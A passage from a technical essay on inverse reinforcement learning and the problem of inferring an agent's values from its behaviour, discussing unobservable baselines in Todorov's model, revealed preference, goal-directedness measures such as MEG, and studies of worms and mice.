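2. The observer cannot see the baseline.
3. For any observed transitions, some baseline makes all states equally valuable.
4. Therefore the values come from the observer's choice of baseline, not from the agent.

The first premise is just Todorov's formula. If state A leads to B or C, then

V(B) − V(C) = ln [u(B|A)/u(C|A)] − ln [p(B|A)/p(C|A)],

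which is the log-odds in the record minus the log-odds under the baseline. In the earlier example, where B followed A 80% of the time, a 50/50 baseline gave a difference of 1.39. With an 80/20 baseline the difference is 0. With a 90/10 baseline it is ln 4 − ln 9 = −0.81, so the state that the agent reaches four times out of five is now the worse one. Without control the system would have gone to B even more often, and the agent must be holding it back. So even the sign of the answer depends on the baseline.

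The second premise differs from ordinary IRL. As Cao and colleagues note, an observer who sees the agent take every action in every state often enough can estimate the transition probabilities from the record. But an agent that is always in control never shows its baseline, however long the record is.

Kohjima, Matsubayashi and Sawada (2017), in *Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Linearly Solvable MDP*, proved the third premise by showing that the record cannot determine both the baseline and the state costs. They wanted to infer people's interests from their movements around a city, but they could not observe the baseline, which would be the movements of someone equally interested in every place. If every state cost is zero, the agent gains nothing from control, so its best transitions are the baseline itself. An observer can therefore reproduce any record exactly by setting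 the baseline equal to the observed transitions and every state cost to zero.

Zero is not the only value function that fits. For any V at all, the baseline

p(x'|x) = u(x'|x) exp[−V(x')] / Σ u(y|x) exp[−V(y)], summing over next states y,

makes the observed transitions optimal. Kohjima and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with two states. Making one of them K times less likely relative to the other under the baseline, and raising its discounted value by ln K, leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged.

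All three premises are therefore true. But the conclusion follows only if nothing constrains the observer's choice of baseline.

### What a fixed baseline rules out

If the observer has to choose a baseline before seeing the record, most possible records fit no value function. With n states, the record can contain up to n(n − 1) free transition probabilities, because the probabilities out of each state must sum to 1. A value function supplies only n − 1 independent differences in value, so with ten states there are 9 differences to fit 90 probabilities.

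For example, suppose A leads to B and C in an 80/20 split, D leads to the same two states in a 30/70 split, and the baseline is 50/50 from both A and D. V(B) − V(C) would have to be 1.39 to fit the transitions from A and −0.85 to fit those from D, so no V fits both. If the record contains equal numbers of departures from A and D, the best-fitting difference is 0.20, which predicts a 55/45 split from each. With 100 departures from each state, the gap between 80% and 30% is about seven standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance.

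This is the main reply to the charge of circularity. A method that could find values in anything would have found them here.

The observer could still make the model fit by changing the baseline for D to about 10/90, so that the transitions from D also imply a difference of 1.39. That change would commit the observer to the claim that D would lead to C about nine times in ten without control, which someone may be able to check. As with the inconsistent battery log earlier, the states or the choice model could also be wrong, so the test applies to them and the baseline jointly.

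A good fit doesn't show that the baseline is right. Suppose A and D both had 80/20 splits. With 50/50 baselines, both comparisons would make B better than C by 1.39, and with 80/20 baselines, both would make B and C equally good. In general, if the observer's baseline is wrong about the odds of each next state by a factor that depends only on that state, the comparisons will still be consistent with each other and the whole error will go into V. The valueless baseline fits perfectly because the observer copied it from the record. So the reply refutes the claim that any values will fit a given baseline, but the observer needs evidence from outside the record to choose the baseline.

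### Where a baseline could come from

For a car or a pendulum, mechanics supplies the baseline, provided someone has decided where the controller ends. An animal's nerves obey physical laws as much as its limbs do, so a complete physical model of the animal, brain included, would predict the observed transitions, and using it as the baseline would make every value zero. The line between driver and machine is easy to draw in a car, but it has no obvious counterpart in a recording of neurons or network activations, where the same variables may both exert control and be controlled.

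The baseline can also come from the agent's own earlier behaviour. *Value-complexity tradeoff explains mouse navigational learning* compares a trained mouse's movements with the default choices of a naive mouse, which does not know where the target platform is. An experimenter can observe naive mice before training, so this baseline doesn't depend on the record it helps to explain. For a language model, the analogous baseline is the model before further training.

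Using the behavior of naive mice as the baseline narrows the question. If naive mice already prefer to stay near a wall, that preference becomes part of the baseline, and the inferred values describe only what the mouse has learned since. The choice of default also affects results in studies of people. *Humans account for cognitive costs when finding shortcuts* notes that the best trade-off between reward and the information needed to obtain it depends on the default policy.

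Kohjima and colleagues' own solution is to observe several agents that have different costs but share a baseline. This seems natural for a city, where everyone uses the same streets. Suppose that from A, one person goes to B 80% of the time and to C otherwise, while another goes to each half the time. Subtracting the second person's log-odds from the first's removes the baseline and shows that the first person's preference for B over C exceeds the second's by 1.39. But the first person may like B while the second is indifferent, if the baseline is 50/50, or the first may be indifferent while the second dislikes B, if the baseline is 80/20. A shared baseline therefore determines only how the agents' values differ, and a preference they all have can be mistaken for part of the baseline.

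Kohjima and colleagues get a single answer by adding a Bayesian prior, an assumption made before seeing the data about which answers are likely. Their prior favours values close to zero and roughly even baselines, and the program learns from the data how strongly to favour them. The data alone can't separate a shared taste from the baseline, so the prior determines the split between the two.

They tested this on a simulated grid with an even baseline and four agents, each with a different goal. The estimates came closer to the true values and baseline as the number of observed transitions from each state rose from 5 to 20. This is a favourable case, because the even baseline fit the prior and the agents' goals were in different places.

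They also used smartphone navigation data from cars in a district of Yokohama, treating late-morning, afternoon and evening traffic as three agents. After training on five days of data, their method predicted the next day's movements better than Dvijotham and Todorov's method did with an even baseline. Their method also gave high values to places near attractions. The better predictions are evidence against the even baseline, but they don't support this division between baseline and value over others that would predict the same movements. If the waterfront attracts drivers at all hours, the method could count some of its appeal as part of the road layout.

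The most direct approach is to switch off the agent's control and record what happens. With the can-collecting robot, someone could disconnect the program that makes its decisions and keep logging the battery. If low charge still leads to high charge nine times in ten, the office staff must be plugging the robot in, and the original log is no evidence that the robot was steering toward a full battery.

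This is harder to do with an animal or a neural network, because switching off control usually changes other things too. Anaesthesia stops a mouse from pursuing food, but it also changes how its neurons fire, so the baseline may describe a different system. The baseline must also allow every transition that the agent makes. If the disconnected robot's battery runs flat and stays flat, the KL penalty for recharging is infinite and the model can't assign the robot any finite values. An experimenter could disable control in several ways and compare the inferred values, which would at least show how much they depend on the method.

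### Replacing the baseline with a physical law

Huang, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *FP-IRL*, try to infer the transition probabilities and the reward together, without a separately measured baseline. Their method needs a record of actions as well as states, and it uses the Fokker-Planck equation, which describes how a cloud of randomly moving particles drifts and spreads.

They treat each combination of state and action as a point on a landscape ψ(x,a). The point drifts downhill at a rate equal to the slope, while noise pushes it in random directions. Their program estimates the shape of the landscape from how the distribution of points changes over time, and then derives the transition probabilities from it. To turn the landscape into values, they add a conjecture:

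ψ(x,a) = −Q(x,a).

The system always drifts toward state-action pairs that are more valuable to the agent. The observer can then assume a discount factor and calculate a reward using the inverse soft Bellman calculation described earlier, or its ordinary counterpart.

The evidence offered for the conjecture is a similarity of form. Once the cloud of points settles, the probability of each action in a given state is a softmax of −ψ, and a soft-optimal agent's choices are a softmax of Q. But adding any function of state to Q leaves those choices unchanged, so the similarity supports the conjecture only for comparisons between actions in the same state. An observer needs comparisons between states to find V, and those depend on the conjecture alone.

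The conjecture seems too strong for most systems. It has much the same effect as assuming a baseline with no drift, so that every systematic movement counts as the pursuit of value. If a current carries a cell downstream, the method will infer that the cell values being downstream. Huang and colleagues' synthetic test does not address this problem, because they used the conjecture to generate the transitions from a chosen value function. Recovering that function tests the algorithm, not the conjecture. They also applied the method to the movement of cancer cells, but the true transition function there is unknown.

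### Revealed preference

Economists have faced a version of the circularity charge since Samuelson proposed, in the 1930s and 1940s, to derive people's preferences from their choices. If "she prefers tea" just means that she chooses tea, then "she chose tea because she prefers it" explains nothing. Sen objected in 1977 that one can define a person's interests so that every choice appears to further them.

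The usual defence is that a set of choices can be inconsistent even though a single choice can't. If a shopper picks apples over pears on Monday and pears over apples on Tuesday, at the same prices, no fixed strict ranking of the two fruits fits both choices. The 80/20 and 30/70 splits from A and D are inconsistent in the same way.

But whether choices are inconsistent depends on how the observer describes the options. In another of Sen's examples, a polite guest takes an apple when there are two in the basket but takes nothing when only one is left. The guest seems to prefer an apple to nothing and also nothing to an apple. We can restore consistency by treating "the last apple" as a different option, but this requires knowing something about manners. Thoma, defending revealed preference in 2021, accepts that economists must draw on people's beliefs to describe their options, but argues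 that preferences can still be patterns of choice. This seems right, but some of the content of the preferences then comes from the description of the options. Likewise, when an observer divides an agent's internal activity into states, some of the content of the inferred values comes from that division.

There are also patterns of behaviour that no reward can describe. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, consider an agent with two actions in each of two states, and therefore four policies. Suppose three are equally good and only the one that always takes the second action is bad. If a reward depends only on the current state and action, and switching to the second action in either state alone does not lower the policy's value, then switching in both states cannot lower it either. Such a reward can still rank the bad policy below the other three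 if those need not be equally good.

This shows that describing a task by a reward is a substantive claim. The result is less useful to an observer with a single record because, as earlier sections showed, one can always find a reward that fits a single policy. The observer would need to know how the agent ranks policies it isn't following.

### Values or irrationality

The observer also has to assume something about how well the agent pursues its values. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits an agent into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the agent's rationality and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that revealed preference is often a good approximation, but point out that a person who fails to achieve a goal did not necessarily want to fail.

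They prove that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. A robot that always recharges when its charge is low might like being charged and plan well, or dislike being charged and plan as badly as possible. It might also have no reward at all and a planner that produces the same behaviour whatever the reward, which is the counterpart of Kohjima and colleagues' valueless baseline. Watching the robot in more environments doesn't necessarily help, because it could be planning as badly as possible in all of them.

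Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably identify the robot's values. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward. Any explanation of the robot's behaviour contains enough information to compute that behaviour. A few more lines of code can turn the behaviour into a planner that ignores rewards, and attach a reward of zero. The shortest explanation of this kind is therefore never much longer than the shortest explanation of any other kind. Similarly, reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner reverse it back produces an explanation with opposite values that is only slightly longer.

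They also argue that the explanations people find reasonable are more complex than these degenerate ones. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers can influence how much they are willing to pay for goods, and the effect is apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's values would have to include the size of this bias for each product and each person. This part of the argument is a conjecture, based partly on the variety of people's judgements about what is rational and the long failure to find a simple theory.

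The consequences could be serious for an assistant trying to help someone whose planner is unknown, because whatever the assistant does, its shortfall under some compatible reward function is at least half the largest possible in that environment.

The phrase "slightly longer" is a weakness in the argument about simplicity. Under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so one that is 10 bits longer is about 1,000 times less likely. The two sign reversals might therefore make the opposite values improbable. But the length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds only for languages that can express such operations briefly. Nobody has found a principled way to choose a language, so a difference of a few bits is weak evidence of what someone wants.

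Another reply is that the degenerate explanation may still contain the values. If the shortest way to describe the robot's behaviour is to compute it from a value function, then the shortest description of a planner that "ignores rewards" will include that computation, and so will contain something with the structure of a value function even though the reward is labelled zero. This is a good reason to take values seriously as a description, although it doesn't determine their sign.

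Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the problem is hopeless. People regularly judge what others want and often agree, so they must share assumptions beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a likely reward or a roughly rational plan and don't follow from observed behaviour. Todorov's control cost and baseline are assumptions of this kind.

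Their theorem is about observers who see only behaviour. Someone who can inspect the robot's program might find that it predicts the charge resulting from each action and chooses the action with the highest predicted charge. That would be strong evidence against the hypothesis that the robot's planner does the opposite of what the robot wants. The observer would still have to identify the prediction and show that the program uses it, which is much easier in a program written by engineers than in one produced by training.

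### A stone at the bottom of a hill

A different response to circularity is to define value by where the agent spends its time. Friston and Ao (2011), in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, do this as part of the free energy principle, a theory that describes living things as keeping themselves in the states they expect to occupy. A fish is usually in water, so a fish out of water is in a surprising state. Surprise here is the negative logarithm of a state's probability. The value of a state is the opposite:

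V(x) = ln (long-run probability of occupying x).

Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value*, propose a version of this to avoid circularity. They object that reinforcement learning explains optimal behaviour as maximizing value, but defines value only as what optimal behaviour maximizes. In their alternative, the agent has prior beliefs about which states it will occupy and acts to make its sensations match them. Value is then the logarithm of the evidence for the agent's model of the world. The beliefs come from slower processes, such as learning and natural selection.

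We can test the definition on a stone at the bottom of a hill. Suppose small tremors move the stone, and it spends 99% of its time at the bottom and 1% on the slope. By this definition, being at the bottom is worth ln 99 ≈ 4.6 more to the stone than being on the slope. Friston and Ao work through a closely related case, an object of unit mass moving with friction in an energy landscape. In their formula, surprise is the sum of the object's potential and kinetic energy, so value is highest when the object is at rest at the lowest point.

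The definition also can't distinguish the three explanations of the office robot's battery log. The robot spends 9 steps in every 14 at high charge, so high charge is worth ln(9/5) ≈ 0.59 more than low charge, whether the robot is seeking charge, seeking cans or waiting for someone to plug it in. OptV gave the same number earlier from the totals with an even baseline.

By contrast, Todorov's model gives the right answer for the stone if the baseline includes gravity, friction and the tremors. The stone's movements then match the baseline exactly, so all the differences in value are zero. With a uniform baseline, the model would give the same wrong answer as the occupancy definition. For the stone, then, the distinction between movement that has a purpose and movement that doesn't depends entirely on the baseline.

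Defenders of the free energy principle accept that it covers stones. *On Bayesian mechanics* treats this as an advantage, since cognition should obey the same physical laws as everything else and shouldn't need a special life force. It presents the principle as a piece of mathematics, like the principle of stationary action, and says it becomes testable only when someone uses it to model a particular system. This is a reasonable defence of the principle as physics, but it means abandoning the idea that having such a value function is evidence of having goals. Friston and Ao themselves write that "one can derive a cost-function from any flow".

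*Toward an Embodied, Embedded Predictive Processing Account* argues that this generality makes the principle less useful as an explanation. For example, two pendulum clocks on the same beam gradually synchronize, and the principle implies that each clock infers the other's state.

A more promising reply distinguishes between kinds of systems. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) separates inert particles from active ones, and ordinary particles from "strange" ones, which we can describe as inferring their own actions. A stone could then have a value function in the formal sense without being an agent. But the distinction would depend on the system's structure, which an observer would have to establish separately because it can't be inferred from the probabilities of the system's states.

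The states an agent prefers can differ from the ones it occupies. *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* explains that we can express goals either as utilities or as a desired distribution over outcomes. An animal in a drought may be thirsty most of the time without valuing thirst. To describe its preferences correctly, we would need a desired distribution rather than the distribution of states it actually occupies. The observer therefore needs a way to find the desired distribution other than counting how often the animal is thirsty.

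### Measuring whether a goal helps to predict

An observer can ask how much better any goal predicts the agent's behaviour than no goal, rather than which goal fits. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls for definitions of goals and beliefs precise enough to measure whether an AI system has them. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) offer one such measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*.

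To compute it for a known goal, the observer expresses the goal as a utility function and finds the soft-optimal policy for it, using whatever temperature best predicts the agent's choices. MEG is the improvement over predicting that every action is equally likely:

MEG = average of [ln π_soft(a|x) − ln (1/k)], added up over the agent's decisions,

where k is the number of available actions. In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse in the middle of a corridor knows whether there is cheese to the left or to the right, and goes toward it 80% of the time. The best prediction has an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69. The first figure is also the KL divergence of an 80/20 split from a 50/50 one, which is what the mouse would pay for control in Todorov's model with an even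 baseline.

MEG also has a baseline, the uniform policy, which is as much a choice as any other. MEG is more informative because the cheese's location varies. Suppose a mouse turns right 80% of the time out of habit. If the cheese is always on the right, the mouse's behavior scores 0.19 and looks like a preference for cheese. If the cheese is equally often on each side, the mouse finds it only half the time and its behavior scores 0.

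MEG has several properties that such a measure should have. Multiplying the utility function by a constant doesn't change MEG, because the best temperature adjusts to match. MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is zero for any outcome the agent can't influence. A stone that can do only one thing also scores zero, because assuming it has a goal can't improve predictions of its behavior. However, a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time scores the same 0.19 as one that seeks it that often, unless the observer adds a sign to show the direction.

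Rajcic and Søgaard object that, in a maze without cheese, zero is also the highest possible score, so every mouse there is as directed toward cheese as it could be. This is a problem if the score is supposed to reveal what the mouse wants. MacDermott and colleagues recommend interpreting it as a measure of evidence, which makes this less of a problem, because a maze without cheese provides no evidence about whether a mouse wants cheese.

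"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tested its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), on a small windy grid where the agent had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. MEG fell toward zero as the agent's actions were made more random. Another test enlarged the goal from one square to a longer strip. MEG for the true goal fell, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that the agent was trying. But MEG stayed high when a neural network searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour, because the agent always headed for the nearest part of the strip and so looked as if it wanted only those squares.

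A related result makes it hard to separate means from ends. If an agent can influence an outcome only through some intermediate variable, it will appear at least as goal-directed toward that variable as toward the outcome. If the robot's decisions could affect how many cans it collected only through its battery charge, it would score at least as high for charge as for cans, even if it cared only about cans. To tell the two goals apart, the observer would have to find a situation in which the number of cans collected no longer depended on charge.

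The choice of variables can also bring back the circularity. If the utility function can depend directly on the agent's actions, every agent that acts predictably gets the highest possible score, because a utility function can reward whatever the agent does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining utility over other variables, and they note that measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward its own text would not be very informative. But if the observer leaves out the variable the agent cares about, the score may be misleadingly low.

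To compute the measure, the observer needs a log and must also be able to run other policies in the agent's environment and see what they lead to. In large environments, the calculation may be too slow to be practical. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions could help distinguish true goals from goals that fit only the original data, because true goals should keep predicting behaviour after the environment changes. They leave this to future work.

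They also propose applying MEG to utility functions that take a network's hidden states as input. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals have a recognizable form inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but the classifier did no better than chance. This is evidence that goals are hard to identify from raw weights, but we can conclude little from it about activations, which show what a network is doing with a particular input. An observer who uses activations still has to decide which of them to treat as the agent's state.

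## Choosing the internal states: evidence from animals

An observer of an animal also has to choose which variables to record. A mouse has a position, a direction of travel, a level of thirst and a memory of where it has been. Two observers who record different variables can infer different value functions for the same mouse.

### How the wrong states mislead

Suppose a mouse in the middle of a cage can go to food or to water, and without control it would go to each half the time. When it is hungry, it goes to the food 80% of the time, so by Todorov's formula reaching the food is worth ln 4 ≈ 1.39 more to it than reaching the water. When it is thirsty, it goes to the water 80% of the time, and the difference is −1.39. An observer who logs only the mouse's position merges the hungry and thirsty states, and the inferred difference then depends on how often the mouse was hungry:

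| Choices made while hungry | Choices of food | Inferred V(food) − V(water) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 35% | −0.62 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.62 |

Merging hides two strong preferences in the middle row. In the other rows, it makes the mouse appear to have a mild, constant preference for food or water that it never has.

Merging states can also make an animal with no preference appear to have one. Suppose momentum alone keeps a mouse in a corridor going in the same direction 90% of the time. It always enters at the left end, so it is heading right on 80% of its visits to the midpoint. It then leaves the midpoint to the right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time. With an even baseline, an observer who logs only position will infer that the right side is worth ln(0.74/0.26) ≈ 1.05 more than the left. If the state includes the mouse's direction and the baseline includes its momentum,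 the inferred difference is zero.

Both logs leave out something that affects the next step. This is easy to detect in the corridor, because the mouse's previous position helps to predict its next one even when its present position is known, which could not happen if the present state were sufficient. It is harder to detect in the cage. If hunger lasts for several choices, one visit to the food makes another more likely, so the same test can reveal the omission. But if the mouse were hungry or thirsty at random on each choice, the log of positions would pass the test despite leaving out what the mouse wants.

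Two states are safe to merge if they have the same reward and the same baseline transitions, because Todorov's model then gives them the same value and the same best transitions. If the observer merges two possible next states, x₁ and x₂, that differ in desirability, the merged state appears to have the average desirability

[p(x₁|x) z(x₁) + p(x₂|x) z(x₂)] / [p(x₁|x) + p(x₂|x)].

The weights depend on x, the state the agent is leaving, so the merged state can seem more valuable from one state than from another.

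Splitting a state is harmless if the observer also divides its baseline probability between the parts. A rule such as "every next state is equally likely" does not do this. Suppose an animal goes to B half the time and to C half the time, so an even baseline implies that B and C have equal values. If the observer splits B into two halves that the animal visits equally often, the rule gives each of the three states a baseline probability of 1/3. Each half of B then appears to be worth ln 2 ≈ 0.69 less than C.

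The agent must also be able to detect and influence the variables. Nightfall is no evidence of a mouse's preferences because the mouse can't influence it, just as the wait for a colleague's can was no evidence of the robot's preferences. A variable that the mouse can't detect, such as its coordinates on an experimenter's map, can affect its choices only through something it does detect.

These conditions apply equally to recordings of neurons. *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network* (2021) uses an agent in a maze to argue that the reward of each state is generally uniquely determined if complex policies are penalized. Cao and colleagues' results show that this also requires the agent to have enough influence over which state comes next.

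### Worms on a temperature gradient

The fullest application of Todorov's model to an animal is to *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. Worms kept at a constant temperature with plenty of food later seek out that temperature, while worms kept there without food avoid it. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) studied how the worms do this in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*.

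They kept worms at 20°C, with or without food, and then placed 80 to 150 of them at the centre of an agar plate that was warmer at one end. They used three gradients (14 to 20°C, 17 to 23°C and 20 to 26°C) and tracked the worms with a camera for an hour. Fed worms gathered around 20°C on all three.

Yamaguchi and colleagues chose temperature, T, and its rate of change, dT, as the states because earlier work had shown that a pair of sensory neurons called AFD responds to the rate of change. They left out the worm's position on the plate because a worm cannot know it. They calculated T and dT from each worm's track rather than recording the sensory signals themselves.

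Their baseline is a worm whose temperature keeps changing at about the same rate. The next temperature follows a bell curve centred on the present temperature plus the change expected at the present rate, and the next dT follows a bell curve centred on the present dT. They note that the model would also work with other distributions.

They then divided the possible combinations of T and dT into a grid and estimated V with OptV, Dvijotham and Todorov's algorithm. Some cells had little data, so they added a smoothness constraint. The program maximised

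log-likelihood − λ Σ [V(x) − V(y)]², summing over neighbouring cells x and y.

To set λ and the widths of the two bell curves, they split the data into nine parts, fitted the model to eight, and tested its predictions on the ninth. They repeated this with each part held out in turn and kept the settings that predicted best on average. In a test on artificial data with a known value function, the smoothness constraint reduced the squared error by 88%.

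They repeated the analysis on starved worms and on fed worms in which they had destroyed one type of sensory neuron:

| Worms | Movement | Inferred desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Fed | Gathered near 20°C | Highest at 20°C with no change in temperature |
| Starved | Dispersed, avoiding the warm region | Lower at 20°C than at surrounding temperatures |
| Without AFD neurons | Moved toward the cold | Higher at lower temperatures, whatever the rate of change |
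| Without AWC neurons | Gathered near 20°C | Similar to fed worms |
| Without ASI neurons | Gathered near 20°C | Similar to fed worms |

The fed worms' map had a diagonal band and a horizontal band. The diagonal band favoured warming when the worm was below 20°C and cooling when it was above. Yamaguchi and colleagues call this directed migration, and compare it to a controller that responds to both its distance from a target and how fast it is approaching. The horizontal band favoured keeping to any constant temperature. They call this isothermal migration, and it fits earlier observations of worms circling along lines of equal temperature. Starved worms had only the horizontal band, so they appeared to avoid 20°C using temperature alone.

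Several checks supported the fed worms' map. A model with both variables predicted held-out transitions better than one with temperature alone (p = 0.0002). Simulated worms that followed the inferred values from starting points of 15, 20 and 25°C mostly ended up near 20°C. Yamaguchi and colleagues also made 1,000 shuffled versions of the temperature records that preserved their autocorrelation (how strongly each reading resembled the ones before it). Both bands were stronger in the real data than expected by chance (p < 0.001 for each).

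The method did not capture sharp turns. Worms alternate between long runs, in which they change direction slightly, and brief turns through large angles. Far more of the data came from runs, and the inferred desirability was unrelated to how often the worms turned sharply. Worms may make some of their most important decisions in those turns, so the map describes how they steer during runs rather than their whole strategy.

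### What depends on the worm's baseline

The horizontal band is the finding that depends most on the choice of baseline. In the assumed baseline, dT stays the same on average. But a worm that crawls at a steady speed, turns at random and is indifferent to temperature would not match this baseline. When it is heading straight up the gradient, any turn slows its warming, so its dT tends to drift back toward zero. With the assumed baseline, this drift would show up in OptV's results as a preference for constant temperature.

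The comparison with shuffled records partly addresses this objection. The shuffled records have the same autocorrelation as the real records, so they should contain much of the same drift, yet the real band was stronger. A more direct check would be to record worms on a plate with a uniform temperature, lay an imaginary gradient over their tracks, and use the resulting T and dT as the baseline.

The heights of the peaks depend on the widths of the bell curves because, as with Kalman's controller, the same steering implies larger differences in value when there is less noise. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose the widths that best predicted the worms' movements, so they did not measure the noise independently.

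The comparison between one and two variables is also less conclusive than its p-value suggests. A model whose only state is temperature cannot represent momentum, so adding dT should improve its predictions even for a worm that never responds to dT. The result shows that dT belongs in the state, but not that worms value some rates of change over others. A fairer test of that would use a baseline that keeps both variables in the state but lets V depend on temperature alone.

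The better evidence that worms use dT is that the diagonal band disappeared when the AFD neurons, which sense dT, were removed. The difference between fed and starved worms is also fairly reliable, because subtracting one group's values from the other's cancels any baseline they share. It would be less reliable if starvation changed how worms move when they aren't steering.

The simulation check doesn't help choose a baseline, because many pairs of baseline and values reproduce the same transitions. The question of which baseline to choose also arises for *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Collective Animal Movement* (2020), which uses Todorov's model for animals that move in groups.

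### Beliefs as internal states

Temperature and its rate of change may be a sufficient state for a worm on a plate, but many decisions depend on a longer history. *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models* (2026) analyses mice that choose between two ports. One port gives water 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities have a 2% chance of swapping after each trial. If a mouse tries the left port on its first attempt and gets nothing, the probability that left is the better port is 20%. If it had got water there on the two previous trials, the probability is about 74%. The state must therefore carry more information than the last outcome, and the probability that left is better is sufficient.

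*Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) uses such probabilities, or beliefs, as the states. If the animal updates its beliefs by the rules of probability, each new belief depends only on the previous one, the animal's action and what it has just observed. The experimenter can't see the beliefs, but can infer them from what the animal saw and did.

Their example is an animal that forages from two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random in each, and the colour of a box gives an unreliable hint about whether it contains food. Opening a box carries a penalty equal to 0.3 of a piece of food, and each of the two steps between the boxes carries a penalty of 0.2. The animal may be wrong about how often food appears, so the observer has to infer its beliefs and its penalties together.

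A simplified version shows why this is hard. Suppose an animal has emptied a box, and food then appears with a probability of 15% per step and stays there. The animal opens the box as soon as the probability of food exceeds the effort of opening it, on a scale where the food is worth 1. If the effort is 0.3, the animal should wait three steps, when the probability reaches 39%. If it waits five steps instead, it may know the true rate but find opening the box more effortful, at 0.5, or the effort may be 0.3 and it may believe that food appears only 8% of the time. Recording more waits of five steps would not distinguish these explanations. Showing the animal a box that clearly contains a morsel worth 0.4 would, because it would open the box only if the effort were 0.3.

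Wu and colleagues tested their method on a simulated agent that thought food appeared and disappeared faster than it did, and recovered both its mistaken assumptions and its costs. The observer knew the structure of the task and had to estimate only a few numbers. Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, extended the approach to continuous movement, with simulated agents that steer toward a briefly visible "firefly" in virtual reality. They warn that inferring an agent's model of the world and its rewards together is "in general, an ill-posed problem" unless the observer restricts the possibilities. They also point out that a good fit to real data doesn't show that the animal belongs to the family of agents the observer considered, whereas the simulated agents in both papers did belong to it.

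### Mistakes that look like preferences

An observer who ignores an agent's false beliefs can infer the wrong rewards, as with the robot that wrongly distrusted its charger. People tend to underestimate inertia, so someone steering a spacecraft in a video game may overshoot the landing pad. A standard IRL program may then infer that the player wanted to land beyond the pad.

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) simulated users in a grid world who acted almost optimally given their beliefs about what their actions would do, but whose beliefs were wrong. Maximum causal entropy IRL (Ziebart et al., 2010) failed to learn the users' rewards when it assumed they knew the true transition probabilities, but learned accurate rewards when Reddy and colleagues gave it an estimate of the users' beliefs.

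To estimate those beliefs, they first watched each user perform tasks with known rewards. The program searched for the transition probabilities T that made the user's actions most probable under the soft Bellman equation. Unlike in ordinary IRL, the observer here knows r and infers T. The observer can then use T to infer the rewards of other tasks with ordinary IRL.

Even with known rewards, several sets of beliefs may explain the actions equally well. For example, if the only task is to reach a certain door, any behavior is consistent with the user believing that every action leads straight to the door. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks with different goals, or assumed that the user expected only outcomes that some action could really produce. Their method can in principle work without known rewards, but they found that it then usually failed to learn the correct beliefs.

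They also tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game like the one above. The inferred beliefs explained the players' actions better than the true physics did. The program could then infer where a player was trying to go and choose the action that would actually lead there. This is evidence that the beliefs captured something about the players' intentions, because the program used them to help with the game and not only to describe past play. But the method relied on tasks whose rewards the experimenters had set, which people can accept more easily than animals can.

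### Mice whose rewards change

An animal's goals can change even when its beliefs are correct. Researchers have studied this mainly with one set of recordings, from *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (2021). Mice moved freely in the dark for seven hours through a branching maze with 127 locations. Ten of them were thirsty and could get water at one dead end, at most once every 90 seconds. Yet the mice spent about 90% of their time in the maze exploring, and a single fixed reward for water would explain little of that behavior.

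Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let the rewards vary smoothly over time. They gave each location x the reward

r_t(x) = Σ α_k(t) u_k(x), summing over maps k.

Each map u_k assigns a fixed reward to every location, and its weight α_k(t) varies over time. For the thirsty mice, the method found one map centred on the water and another on the way out. The weights sometimes changed abruptly, although the model favoured gradual change.

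Later models made the changes discrete. *Multi-Intention Inverse Q-Learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2024) divides an animal's path into segments and infers a separate reward function for each kind of segment. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar model to people in repeated games where each player decides how much to contribute to a common fund.

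*Modeling Complex Animal Behavior with Latent State Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jha, Geadah and Pillow, 2024) models a mouse as always being in one of a few hidden internal states, each with its own reward map. The mouse chooses its moves by the softmax rule within each internal state and switches to another between steps with a fixed probability. Jha and colleagues estimated the maps and the switching probabilities together, fitting the model to each of the ten thirsty mice separately. Three internal states were usually enough. Every mouse had a water-seeking state, in which it typically spent less than half of its time.

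This model infers values only from the mouse's moves through the maze, although its sequence of internal states resembles the record described at the start, from which one might infer what the agent wants. The model doesn't treat switches between internal states as choices and gives them no reward, control cost or baseline, so the switching probabilities don't show which internal state the mouse would prefer.

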